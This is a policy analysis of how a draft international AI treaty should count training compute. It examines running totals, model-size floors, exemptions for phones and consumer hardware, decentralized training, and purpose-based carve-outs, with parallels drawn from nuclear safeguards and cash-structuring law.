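The final guidelines also exclude safety tests, failed experiments, and the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory from the total. Leaving out that recalculation would lower the figure for the 405-review iPhone run from 1.2 × 10¹⁶ to about 7.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

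How to count live use is less clear. In the second example, the model writes text for customers and then trains on it. If that writing counted as generating training data, the computing used in each cycle would grow by a third, to about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the total would reach 10²² FLOP in about 8 days instead of 11. A developer could fairly object that it would have done the computing for that writing anyway, to serve its customers.

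Developers may use any estimation method that they judge accurate to within 30 percent. This margin is wide for a running total, since the developer in the second example might record the crossing of 10²³ FLOP anywhere between day 76 and day 141.

The guidelines have a larger gap where one company modifies another's model. The modifying company takes on a developer's duties if "the modification" uses more than a third of the original model's training computing, but the guidelines don't specify whether several modifications count as one. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, and each adds 30 percent to the computing used for the version it received. The final model has used 1.3³, or about 2.2, times the original amount, although no company exceeded one-third. Adding the modifications together would reveal the increase. The treaty would still have to specify who reports it, and the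 obvious choice is the company whose update brings the total over the threshold.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, also uses a running total. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. The vetoed Senate Bill 1047 instead gave fine-tuning its own compute limit. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a large model fine-tuned with more compute than that limit would have become a separate covered model, while one fine-tuned with less would have been a derivative of the original.

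The running total is harder to evade, but at California's threshold it hardly affects routine updates. The updates in the second example would take about 300 years to add up to 10²⁶ operations. The rule would have much more effect in a treaty with thresholds a thousand or ten thousand times lower.

### Successive runs in the draft agreement

The draft agreement doesn't make clear whether successive training runs count toward a single total. Article IV prohibits "any training run" above the thresholds, which suggests that each run counts separately. In their notes on Article II, however, Scher and colleagues describe the thresholds as limits on the "total operations used to train an AI," which sounds like a limit on the model. Articles II to XV contain no rule for adding runs together.

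An official could try to close the gap by treating months of linked updates as one "computational process" under Article II(5). The definition also covers iterative self-play, in which a model improves over many rounds by competing against itself. But a company that tests and releases a new version every five hours has a good argument that each cycle is a separate run.

If the United States and China disagreed about this, Article XI would give the government responding to a complaint five days to clarify, during which the company could complete another 24 cycles.

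The draft defines much more carefully which chips are counted together. Under Article V, owners may not divide a large cluster into smaller ones to escape monitoring, or rotate unmonitored chips between sites to defeat it. Article II(16) treats distant chips as one cluster if they are networked to perform workloads together. The 20 hospitals in the earlier example, with eight H100s each, would therefore probably have a single covered cluster of 160 chips, even though each hospital alone is below the limit.

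These provisions make it harder to hide a series of runs, but they don't make the series illegal. Suppose the developer in the second example works in a monitored data center. Inspectors can see its chips and may know that it is training a model, but Article IV(3) still lets the developer conduct runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight or approval. The agency's right to test finished models under Article XIII covers only models from declared runs.

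Article VIII comes closest to an anti-splitting rule. It restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds." This could apply to someone who invents a way to split a large run, but a company that adopts short cycles because they improve its product isn't trying to evade anything. In an extreme case, governments could rely on Article I, which commits them not to permit activities that materially advance toward superintelligence.

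A sentence stating that the thresholds apply to all later training in a model's lineage would close most of the gap. Adding it would not require a formal amendment, because Article III lets the agency propose changes to the technical definitions used in Article IV, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

### Precedents from nuclear material and cash

Nuclear safeguards also exempt small quantities. Under paragraphs 36 to 38 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, a government can ask the agency to exempt certain nuclear material, including gram quantities in measuring instruments. There is also a general allowance, which is one kilogram in total for plutonium and enriched uranium.

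The allowance applies to the whole country, so a government with 100 laboratories can't exempt a kilogram in each. If someone wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material, paragraph 38 calls for provision to put the exempt material back under safeguards. The exemption therefore depends on what happens to the material later, much as an exemption for a private adapter would depend on whether anyone merges it.

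The allowance also takes account of how dangerous the material is. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent but above its natural level, the weight that counts towards the kilogram is:

weight × 5 × enrichment²

Eighty kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent count as one kilogram, as do 20 kilograms enriched to 10 percent. An AI treaty could similarly count an update more heavily if it starts from a more capable model, though nobody has a measure of capability as dependable as enrichment.

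A national cap makes sense for plutonium because small amounts from different places can be combined into one large amount. Training in private copies of a model adds up only if someone can merge the copies. The total training on a country's billion personalized phones would exceed any plausible national allowance, so an AI treaty shouldn't copy the national cap used for plutonium. The case for a cap is stronger when one company stores millions of adapters on its own servers and could combine them in an afternoon.

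The United States Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations address deliberate splitting of cash transactions. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. They must also add together smaller transactions if they know that these were made by or for the same person and the total exceeds $10,000 in one business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon therefore triggers a report.

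Someone could still deposit $9,000 a day for a week, so American law separately prohibits structuring, which means arranging transactions to avoid a report. The ban applies even if the person uses several banks and never exceeds the threshold at any of them. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because that is what the shop earned is not structuring.

The difference is the customer's purpose, which can be hard to prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had paid a casino debt with bank cheques of less than $10,000 each, because prosecutors hadn't shown that he knew splitting the payment was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that a defendant meant to avoid the report.

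An AI treaty that relied on a ban against splitting would have the same difficulty. The developer in the second example is like the shopkeeper. It has a commercial reason for its five-hour cycles and could honestly deny intending to evade the treaty. A running total would catch its updates without anyone having to prove a motive. A ban on deliberate splitting would still be useful against developers who tried to get around the total, for example by passing a model between subsidiaries or disguising a merge as a fresh start.

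## Minimum model sizes as an exemption

A model-size floor exempts every model with fewer than a stated number of parameters, such as 1 billion. Engineers choose a model's parameter count before training starts, and an inspector with the finished file can check it without training records. At two bytes per weight, a 2-gigabyte file holds about 1 billion weights. Parameter counts also used to separate phone models clearly from frontier models. Google's keyboard models of 2023 had at most 6.4 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 27,000 times as many.

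Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2024 scholars' draft of a Chinese AI law that would single out foundation models partly by their number of parameters. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets no minimum model size, but the agency could create one under the exceptions in Article IV(4).

### Large tables and long training runs

A floor ignores the amount of training data, so it can catch a cheap run and exempt an expensive one.

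Suppose an online shop's recommender has a row of 64 numbers for each of 20 million customers and products. The table contains 1.28 billion parameters, so a floor of 1 billion would not exempt it. But training on a click adjusts only two of those rows. If the network on top has 2 million weights, training on a billion clicks takes about:

6 × 2 million × 1 billion = 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

An iPhone used the same amount of computing to learn from 405 reviews. Meta's recommenders have trillions of parameters and use far more computing, but an inspector couldn't tell that from the size of their embedding tables.

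Now take a language model just below the floor. It reaches the draft agreement's reporting threshold after:

10²² ÷ (6 × 1 billion) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² tokens

The model would reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP after training on 170 trillion tokens, nearly five times the 36 trillion used for some of the most heavily trained open models. Training it on 36 trillion tokens would still take 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 22 times the reporting threshold, and the minimum model size would exempt the whole run.

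Supporters of a floor could reply that the extra training achieves little. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, use a standard formula for a language model's loss:

loss = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from experiments. More data shrinks only the second term. However long a developer trains a small model, its loss can't fall below a ÷ N^α, so its size limits what it can learn. This would be a strong argument for a minimum model size if the constants were fixed, but they depend on data quality and model design, which developers keep improving.

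### How capable small models have become

Xiao and colleagues also measured how quickly small models are catching up with larger ones. They trained a series of reference models and estimated how large a reference model would need to be to match another model's test scores. They call the ratio capability density:

density = parameters the reference model would need ÷ parameters the model has

Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B has about a third as many parameters as Mistral-7B, which was released four months earlier, but performed at least as well. The journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

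At that rate, density grows almost elevenfold a year. To keep pace, a floor of 1 billion parameters would have to fall to about 93 million after one year and 8.6 million after two. It would reach the size of Google's largest 2023 keyboard model in just over two years. A FLOP threshold that fell threefold each year would take 8.6 years to reach that model.

The trend probably won't continue that far. Xiao and colleagues caution that the rate depends on the tests and reference models they chose. They also assume that their reference models trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density by training it on more data. Part of the apparent progress in small models therefore comes from extra training compute, which a FLOP threshold would count but a minimum model size would not.

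The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MNN team, gives an example. The team wanted a language model that used less than 300 megabytes of memory and wrote at least 200 tokens a second on an iPad Pro, and found that about 300 million parameters was the most these limits allowed. It then trained the model on 4.1 trillion tokens, or about 13,700 per parameter, whereas the 2022 Chinchilla study suggests about 20 for the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Pre-training took about 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, just below the draft's reporting threshold. The team reports that the model outperforms open models of similar size, with particularly strong results in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

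Slightly larger phone models now compete with models that recently needed a powerful computer. Google DeepMind compares its 2026 Gemma 4 models, including the phone-sized E2B and E4B, with Gemma 3 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the previous year.

| Test (percent correct) | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 26B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic knowledge and reasoning) | 60.0 | 69.4 | 82.6 | 67.6 |
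| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 37.5 | 42.5 | 88.3 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 44.0 | 52.0 | 77.1 | 29.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 58.6 | 82.3 | 42.4 |

The gap is even larger on tasks where the model acts on a user's behalf. In a simulated retail job that requires using software tools, E4B scored 57.5 percent and Gemma 3 27B scored 6.6 percent, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*. The comparison somewhat favors the newer models because they reasoned step by step before answering and Gemma 3 did not. But anyone who downloads E4B can use step-by-step reasoning too.

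Training for a single task narrows the gap with the best models further. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) describes a system that builds specialized phone models from base models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The specialized models beat two frontier models on five of ten tasks and matched them on three more. The frontier models saw only five examples of each task in their prompts, so the result is better evidence of the value of specialized training than of the general ability of small models.

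Small models are still unreliable in ways that may not show up in benchmarks. *Less Is More* (2026) describes an attempt to use them to write short hints in a mobile game. A large cloud model almost always follows a fixed data format when asked, while a small model may translate the labels, stop halfway through or fill in wrong values.

Small models also store fewer facts than large ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 facts, many obscure, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them, and earlier research suggests it can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A billion parameters would therefore hold at most about 500 megabytes of facts. Across 100 open models, newer ones recalled no more than older ones of the same size, to within the accuracy of the test. Li concludes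 that the densing law holds for skills such as reasoning but not for factual knowledge. The Gemma scores fit this pattern, since E2B beat the older 27-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming but not on MMLU Pro.

However, a small model's lack of stored facts is a weak safeguard in a treaty about superintelligence. The drafters worry mainly about planning and AI research, which depend heavily on the skills that developers are fitting into smaller models. A model can also look up facts it hasn't stored. A search tool raised Gemma 4 26B's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, from 8.7 to 17.2 percent.

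### Which parameters to count

Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, it uses eight of its 128 selectable sub-networks, called experts, plus one that is always active. As a result, only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters are active for any token. A floor of 4 billion active parameters would exempt it but cover E4B, which has 4.5 billion and did much worse on every test in the table. A size floor should therefore use total parameters. Li found that total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in factual knowledge among mixture-of-experts models, while active parameters explained 41 percent. FLOP estimates should still use active parameters, so a treaty with both a size test and a FLOP test would need both counts.

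A model's total parameter count depends on whether lookup tables are included. E2B has 2.3 billion parameters without its embedding tables and 5.1 billion with them. Leaving out all such tables would exempt the online shop's recommender, but it would also encourage developers to move as many of a language model's weights as possible into tables. A narrower rule could leave out only rows that represent a particular customer or product, but the inspector would then have to find out what each table is for instead of simply reading a number off a file.

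A floor that counted only trained weights would exempt the adapter that Geyko and colleagues trained on an iPhone, but it would also exempt an adapter for Kimi K2.5, a model with more than a trillion parameters. If the floor were 1 billion, a developer could even retrain a whole 100-billion-parameter model in just over 100 runs by changing slightly fewer than a billion weights in each. Counting every weight that the finished system uses would close this gap, but the same floor would no longer exempt the iPhone's 3-billion-parameter model.

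**Numerical precision.** A model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. If the treaty set the minimum size in gigabytes, a developer could fit four times as many weights under it by rounding them from 16 bits to 4. The treaty should count each weight once, whatever its format, and define a weight as a value that training can adjust independently. Otherwise, a developer could pack four 4-bit weights into one 16-bit number and count them as one weight.

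The draft agreement already limits model size indirectly, and precision affects that limit too. Under Article II(16), chips count as a monitored cluster if their combined memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. Ordinary training keeps four numbers for each weight. If each number takes 4 bytes, the largest model that fits below this threshold has about 80 billion parameters, or fewer once the chips store intermediate results. But at 4 bits per weight, the fixed weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 500 gigabytes, so someone could train an adapter for it on unmonitored chips.

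**Several models operated as one.** A developer could train 30 networks with 900 million parameters each, plus a small program that chooses which one answers each question. Every network would be exempt, but together they would resemble a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion parameters. The treaty could add up the parameters of networks that a developer trains to work as a group. It shouldn't add up the parameters of every model in an app, because a phone may use separate small models to recognize speech, translate it and suggest a reply. A size floor also can't account for running a thousand copies of one model, which adds no parameters even if the copies accomplish more together than one could alone.

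### Distillation and model expansion

Developers can also distill a small model from a larger one's outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute tenfold, a rough upper limit based partly on the sizes of the models. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than the model it learned from, but that ratio doesn't show how much compute it would have taken to train an equally good small model without a teacher. In the one direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. The estimates closest to tenfold for matching an earlier model's performance come from reinforcement learning experiments in which one agent learned from another. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these experiments weren't designed to measure compute savings.

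Xiao and colleagues give another reason for caution. They found that distilled and pruned models (pruning removes less important weights) usually had lower capability density than the originals. Distillation can improve a small model, but it doesn't reliably fit the large model's abilities into fewer parameters.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering compute thresholds tenfold for models that reuse others. This would lower the draft agreement's reporting threshold to 10²¹ FLOP, so MNN-Pocket, which learned from four specialized teacher models, would have to be reported. But its developer used those teachers only after ordinary pre-training that took 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the adjustment would greatly overstate how much compute they saved.

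Model expansion works in the opposite direction. The developer trains a small model, then adds new weights and continues training it as a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the computing needed to train the larger model from scratch. This range has a firmer basis than the estimate for distillation, because several of the experiments behind it directly compared the computing needed. But they used models that are small by current standards, and the highest figure comes from an image classifier. For two language models in the same experiment, the savings were 39 and 60 percent.

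A size floor leaves a serious loophole because a developer can train a model below the floor and then expand it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 900 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP and is exempt. The developer then expands the model to 3 billion parameters and trains it for another 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just below the reporting threshold. Neither stage has to be reported, although the finished model took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. To close the loophole, the treaty would have to count all earlier training once a model grew past the floor, so inspectors would need the training records that the floor was supposed to make unnecessary.

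### Requiring a model to be both small and cheap to train

The treaty could combine a size floor with a FLOP threshold by exempting any model that falls below either one, or only models that fall below both. The table uses a floor of 1 billion total parameters and a threshold of 10²² FLOP.

| Training run | Total parameters | FLOP | FLOP test alone | Size test alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
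| Federated keyboard | 6.4 million | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| MNN-Pocket, pre-training | 300 million | 7.4 × 10²¹ | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Small model, 36 trillion tokens | 900 million | 1.9 × 10²³ | Caught | Exempt | Caught |
| Online shop's recommender | 1.3 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | Exempt | Caught | Caught |
| Adapter on one iPhone | 3 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | Exempt | Caught | Caught |
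| Adapter for one bank | 70 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | Exempt | Caught | Caught |
| One cycle of Cursor's Composer | 1.04 trillion | 10²¹ | Exempt | Caught | Caught |

Exempting a model that passes either the size test or the FLOP test would be worse than having no size floor. Every harmless run in the table already passes the FLOP test, so the floor would also exempt only the small model trained on 36 trillion tokens, which inspectors have good reason to examine.

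Requiring both is more useful, because it covers updates to a model as capable as Composer. But at this level it also covers the iPhone, the shop and the bank. Raising the minimum to 10 billion parameters would exempt the iPhone and the shop. The bank's adapter would still need its own allowance, for example up to 10²⁰ FLOP for updates to larger models. An agency couldn't review every such adapter, and a single cycle of Composer would still exceed the allowance.

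With a floor of 10 billion parameters, the joint test would barely affect new models. Training is most efficient at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the best use of 10²² FLOP is a model with roughly 9 billion parameters, which is already below the floor. A floor of 1 billion would force developers to train smaller models on more data than is efficient, making the models somewhat weaker, but it would also deny the exemption to many of the phone models it is meant to protect.

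A minimum size is therefore worth adding only for updates to existing models, where a FLOP threshold can't distinguish a weak starting model from a powerful one. The computing used in the original training would best measure that difference, but developers often keep it secret. An inspector who has the model file can count its parameters instead. If the model is available only over the internet, Li's test can estimate its size from its factual knowledge, though the estimate may be off by a factor of three. This is accurate enough to distinguish a phone model from one with a trillion parameters, but not a model with 8 billion from one with 12 billion.

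## Exemptions by device, network or purpose

Training a phone keyboard's model can stay below every training limit in the draft agreement and still break its hardware rules. Article IV limits the computing used to train a model, while Article V restricts where AI chips may be kept, whatever they are used for. Each government must keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a facility that it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body, where inspectors can monitor it. A training run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval, but Article V does not exempt the chips used for it.

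### When phones become a chip cluster

Scher and colleagues count neural processing units as AI chips, and most recent phones contain one. A manufacturer could object that Article II(12) covers circuits "designed primarily for AI computations," whereas a phone's processor also handles calls and photos. The drafters' notes on chip production support this objection, because the drafters call smartphone chips easy to tell apart from AI chips. But their notes on definitions undermine it, because there they decline to rely on any distinction between AI chips and other chips, and want monitoring for any hardware that could train or run AI and whose combined total exceeds the limit.

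Under Article II(16), chips in different buildings form one cluster if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together." The phones in a federated round fit the second condition well, because they all train the same model for the same server.

Sixteen H100s perform 15,840 trillion operations a second. Google's larger keyboard rounds used 6,500 phones, so they pass the limit if each phone can perform:

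15,840 trillion ÷ 6,500 ≈ 2.4 trillion operations a second

Apple advertised the neural processor in its 2023 iPhone 15 Pro at nearly 35 trillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, the draft's capacity formula gives them half the weight of 16-bit ones, which leaves about 17.5 trillion, or seven times the necessary speed. The definition counts what chips are capable of, even though phones are much slower in actual training. The iPhone 17 Pro in the experiment by Geyko and colleagues sustained about 1.5 trillion operations a second, after starting roughly twice as fast.

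Many cheaper phones would fall short of 2.4 trillion, but that probably wouldn't help Google, because the revised draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That is 0.2 gigabytes for each of 6,500 phones, far less than a current phone has. The phones could also count as linked through their bandwidth alone. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts typical upload speeds at around 60 megabits a second, and 417 such connections add up to 25 gigabits a second. The cluster rule still applies only if the linked chips exceed the computing or memory limit.

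| What the definition adds up | Limit | One phone | Phones needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, at the iPhone 15 Pro's advertised speed | 15,840 trillion operations a second | 17.5 trillion | 906 |
| Computing, at the iPhone 17 Pro's starting speed in training | 15,840 trillion operations a second | About 3.1 trillion | About 5,100 |
| Memory, at 12 gigabytes per phone | 1,280 gigabytes | 12 gigabytes | 107 |
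| Connections, at typical upload speeds (shows only that the phones are linked) | 25 gigabits a second | 0.06 gigabits | 417 |

Google's lawyers could answer some of this. The phones send their updates to a server, not to each other, so arguably no bandwidth connects them. A phone's memory also serves every other app, and the treaty would have to specify whether that memory counts as part of the AI chip. These arguments are reasonable, but a company shouldn't have to win them to improve autocorrect.

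Without an exemption, federated learning on phones could not comply with the treaty. Governments must give the agency a register of each cluster's chips, with their locations and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. They must also announce any planned transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead, and a broken AI chip counts as a working one until the agency has certified its destruction. Google's server chooses a new set of phones for each round, and the phones move with their owners.

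The drafters clearly do not intend this. They note that nobody would accidentally exceed the limit with a few old gaming consoles. They were thinking of chips held by one person or company, but the phrase about networked workloads covers much more because it combines devices owned by strangers.

Deleting the phrase would help the keyboard but create a worse problem, because companies could then link small clusters in different cities over slower connections without declaring any of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a narrower American rule from 2023, Executive Order 14110, which required cloud companies to report a cluster only if it both exceeded 10²⁰ operations a second and had networking of 100 gigabits a second. The draft agreement also sets a size threshold, but a fast connection is only one of the ways a cluster's chips can count as linked. Requiring fast connections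 would exempt phones, but it would also exempt anyone who trains a large model over ordinary internet connections, which several groups have now done.

### Exempting consumer devices

The obvious fix is to exempt consumer devices. A treaty could do this by covering only the chips it lists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares this approach with American export controls. Such a list would suit inspectors, because they could identify a chip by its model number without checking what it was doing.

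A blanket exemption for consumer devices would also cover gaming computers. Their graphics cards are the same kind of processor that companies use for AI training, and the fastest are probably within a factor of ten of an H100's speed. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100, so forty RTX 5090s have as much memory as 16 H100s. Under the exemption, someone could fill a warehouse with these cards without having to declare them.

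A phone exemption carries much less risk of that kind. At the iPhone 15 Pro's launch price of $999, the 906 phones in the table would cost about $905,000, nearly twice what 16 H100s cost in mid-2025. They would also be very poorly suited to training anything large, so nobody would buy phones for this purpose. The main concern is a company whose software already runs on millions of phones that other people paid for.

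Drafters could separate phones from gaming cards by speed. The draft's notes already include a similar threshold for sales, under which governments should monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. A minimum of 0.05 H100-equivalents per device, or about 50 trillion operations a second, would exempt the iPhone 15 Pro from the cluster rules but still cover the fastest gaming cards. Drafters would need to revise it regularly because phones keep getting faster.

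The exemption would also have to appear in more than one article. Article VI requires the agency to track sales of AI chips between member countries and bars sales of other advanced chips outside the coalition unless the agency authorizes them. Its definition of an advanced chip covers nearly any modern phone processor. If phones were exempt only from the cluster rule, a shop would still need permission to export them to a country that hadn't joined.

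Koopmanschap and Barten do not settle whether consumer graphics cards could be used to violate an agreement, but recent training runs suggest an answer, at least for the draft's lower thresholds.

### Training models over the internet

The largest experiments in training models over the internet have grown quickly. Nous Research began training Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, in 2025. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model almost twice that size, trained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that there were about 20 participants, each with eight NVIDIA B200 chips.

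*Agora* (2026) is more relevant to a consumer exemption. It reports on Pluralis-8B, a smaller model trained over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly consumer graphics cards connected over the internet. The system was 63 percent as efficient as H100s in one place. Pluralis, the company behind it, also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards.

| | Pluralis-8B | Covenant-72B |
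|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.6 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 500 billion | About 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Hardware | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards | About 20 participants with eight B200s each |
| Reported quality | Close to a reference model trained in one place | Broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in data centers |
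| Under the draft's training limits | Report and approval | Report and approval |

The quality claims come from the developers, and it would be unfair to compare a 72-billion-parameter model with frontier models. Clark thinks Covenant-72B would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but would seem a bit old-fashioned in 2026. The run still used nearly half the computing needed to reach the threshold at which the draft agreement bans all training.

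A consumer exemption would have made no difference to Covenant-72B. Each participant used eight B200s, which are each more than twice as fast as an H100. Together they are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so each participant would have had to declare its machines anyway. *Orion-100B*, a paper from Macrocosmos, which runs a competing project, puts the price of taking part at about $50 an hour and fairly argues that almost nobody could afford to join.

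Pluralis-8B is the harder case. The system processed about 170,000 tokens a second, at 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations of pooled computing:

170,000 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 40,500 trillion operations a second, or about 41 H100-equivalents

This is two and a half times the cluster limit, and the run used two and a half times the draft's reporting threshold for computing. An exemption for all consumer devices would have removed most of this hardware from the cluster rule. The participants would still have had to report the run under Article IV, but inspectors would have lost the easier of the two ways to notice them.

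Small clusters can be combined to train a larger model than any of them could train alone, so a treaty can't safely judge each owner's hardware in isolation. For the same reason, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers to catch governments that try to evade a treaty in secret.

### What phones lack

Phones are much less suited to this kind of training than gaming computers. At 16 bytes per weight, training a whole copy of a model the size of Covenant-72B takes roughly 1,150 gigabytes of memory. An iPhone 17 Pro lets an app use about 6 gigabytes, enough to train 375 million weights. Training an adapter takes less memory, but it requires a finished model to start from.

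Slow connections are another obstacle. At 60 megabits a second and 2 bytes per weight, a phone can upload the 6.4 million weights of Google's largest 2023 keyboard model in under two seconds, but 72 billion weights would take more than five hours. Epoch AI calculates that training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years without techniques to reduce the traffic. The existing runs show that these techniques can greatly reduce it, so drafters shouldn't treat a slow connection as a permanent safeguard.

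Phones are also slow. At the iPhone's sustained speed, a single phone would need more than 500 years to do the computing for Pluralis-8B. Millions of phones could in principle do it together, but only a company that controlled the software on all of them could coordinate them, and governments know which companies those are.

### A memory limit for small clusters

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that a treaty capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to deal with distributed training, in which small clusters work together. This depends on each participant storing a whole copy of the model. In that case, as Macrocosmos points out, the participant with the least memory limits the size of the model the group can train.

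Orion-100B, the Macrocosmos run, is a good example of what a memory test adds. The project trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 NVIDIA A100 chips in five American data centers, at about 65 percent of the speed of training in one place, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. TAO Daily covers the cryptocurrency network on which the project runs, so its enthusiasm deserves some caution. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the 48 chips equal about 15 H100s, just below the draft's original limit. But even the A100 version with the least memory has 40 gigabytes, so the cluster has at least 1,920 gigabytes in total, enough for the revised draft to cover it.

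A memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes allows an 80-billion-parameter model, which is slightly larger than Covenant-72B. Restricting unmonitored clusters to 8-billion-parameter models would require a limit of 128 gigabytes, which some desktop computers sold to individuals already exceed. A memory limit also fails if participants divide a model between them. No participant in Pluralis-8B ever had the full weights, so a cap on each machine's memory would not have capped the model's size.

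As a fallback, Barnett suggests lowering the size of cluster that may go unmonitored, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 10,000 chips relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Barnett also mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent group might evade them, and giving the job to intelligence agencies. Each of these measures would bring the treaty closer to monitoring private homes, which its drafters want to leave alone.

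Whether phones exceed the memory limit depends on whether inspectors apply it to one place or to a whole network. A family's five phones have perhaps 60 gigabytes in total, far below the limit of 1,280. But 6,500 phones with 12 gigabytes each have 78,000, or 61 times the limit. A memory test that adds up networked devices therefore leaves the keyboard worse off, because 107 phones are enough to fail it instead of several hundred or several thousand.

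Adding up devices' memory is meaningful only when the devices divide one model between them. In federated averaging, every phone trains its own full copy of a small model, so the 6,499 other phones in the round don't let it hold a larger one.

A workable exemption could combine the type of device with the amount of training. Personal devices that stay with their owners would not count as a cluster as long as no model they train together receives more than 10²² FLOP. Google's keyboard would easily qualify, and so would a federated adapter for a 3-billion-parameter model on the scale discussed earlier. Pluralis-8B would not, although it ran mostly on consumer hardware. The exemption could also cover gaming cards while they remain in people's homes, so the treaty would not have to define a phone.

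No device exemption can last if the computing needed for training keeps falling. A card with a fifth of an H100's speed, running at half its theoretical rate for a year, performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/320 of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft bans training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow end, a year-long run on one such card could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run after just over five years of progress, and at the fast end after less than a year and a half. Barnett writes that governing AI through computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

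### Who grants an exemption by purpose

The draft agreement allows exemptions by purpose. Article IV(4) lets the agency authorize "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. A carve-out can permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight. It can also create a presumption of approval for smaller runs that would normally need the agency's permission.

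The Director-General makes the first decision, but the United States and China can each veto the agency's decisions. They also jointly appoint the Director-General, for a four-year term renewable once, and can recall the person early. A company in India or France could therefore lose its exemption because the United States or China objected, and its own government would have no vote unless it had joined the Executive Council.

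A carve-out relaxes only the limits on training in Article IV. The chips remain subject to Article V, so a self-driving car company could train a large model under the carve-out and still have to keep its cluster in a monitored facility.

The draft gives no test for "safe," and some of its named examples are narrower than others. A driving model steers a vehicle, and a road safety agency can test it. "Medical technology" covers a model that finds tumours in scans, but a developer could use the same term for a general language model trained on hospital records. Barnett describes the permitted category as training in "narrow, safe domains," which at least makes narrowness a separate requirement.

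Recommenders are a hard case because their outputs are narrow but their training uses enormous amounts of compute. A phone keyboard doesn't need an exemption because it already falls below the FLOP threshold, but Meta's advertising model might pass that threshold within hours. Meta's model also updates continuously, so the Director-General would be approving a process with no planned end and no final model to test.

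A further question is what the Director-General should consider when deciding whether a recommender is safe. The treaty is about superintelligence, and by that standard a program that ranks videos is fairly harmless. But governments worry about recommenders for other reasons. In 2024 the United States passed a law to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, partly because officials feared that China could influence what the app's users saw. It is easy to imagine the United States vetoing ByteDance's carve-out and China then vetoing Meta's, both for reasons unrelated to the treaty's purpose.

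### When a label outlives the activity

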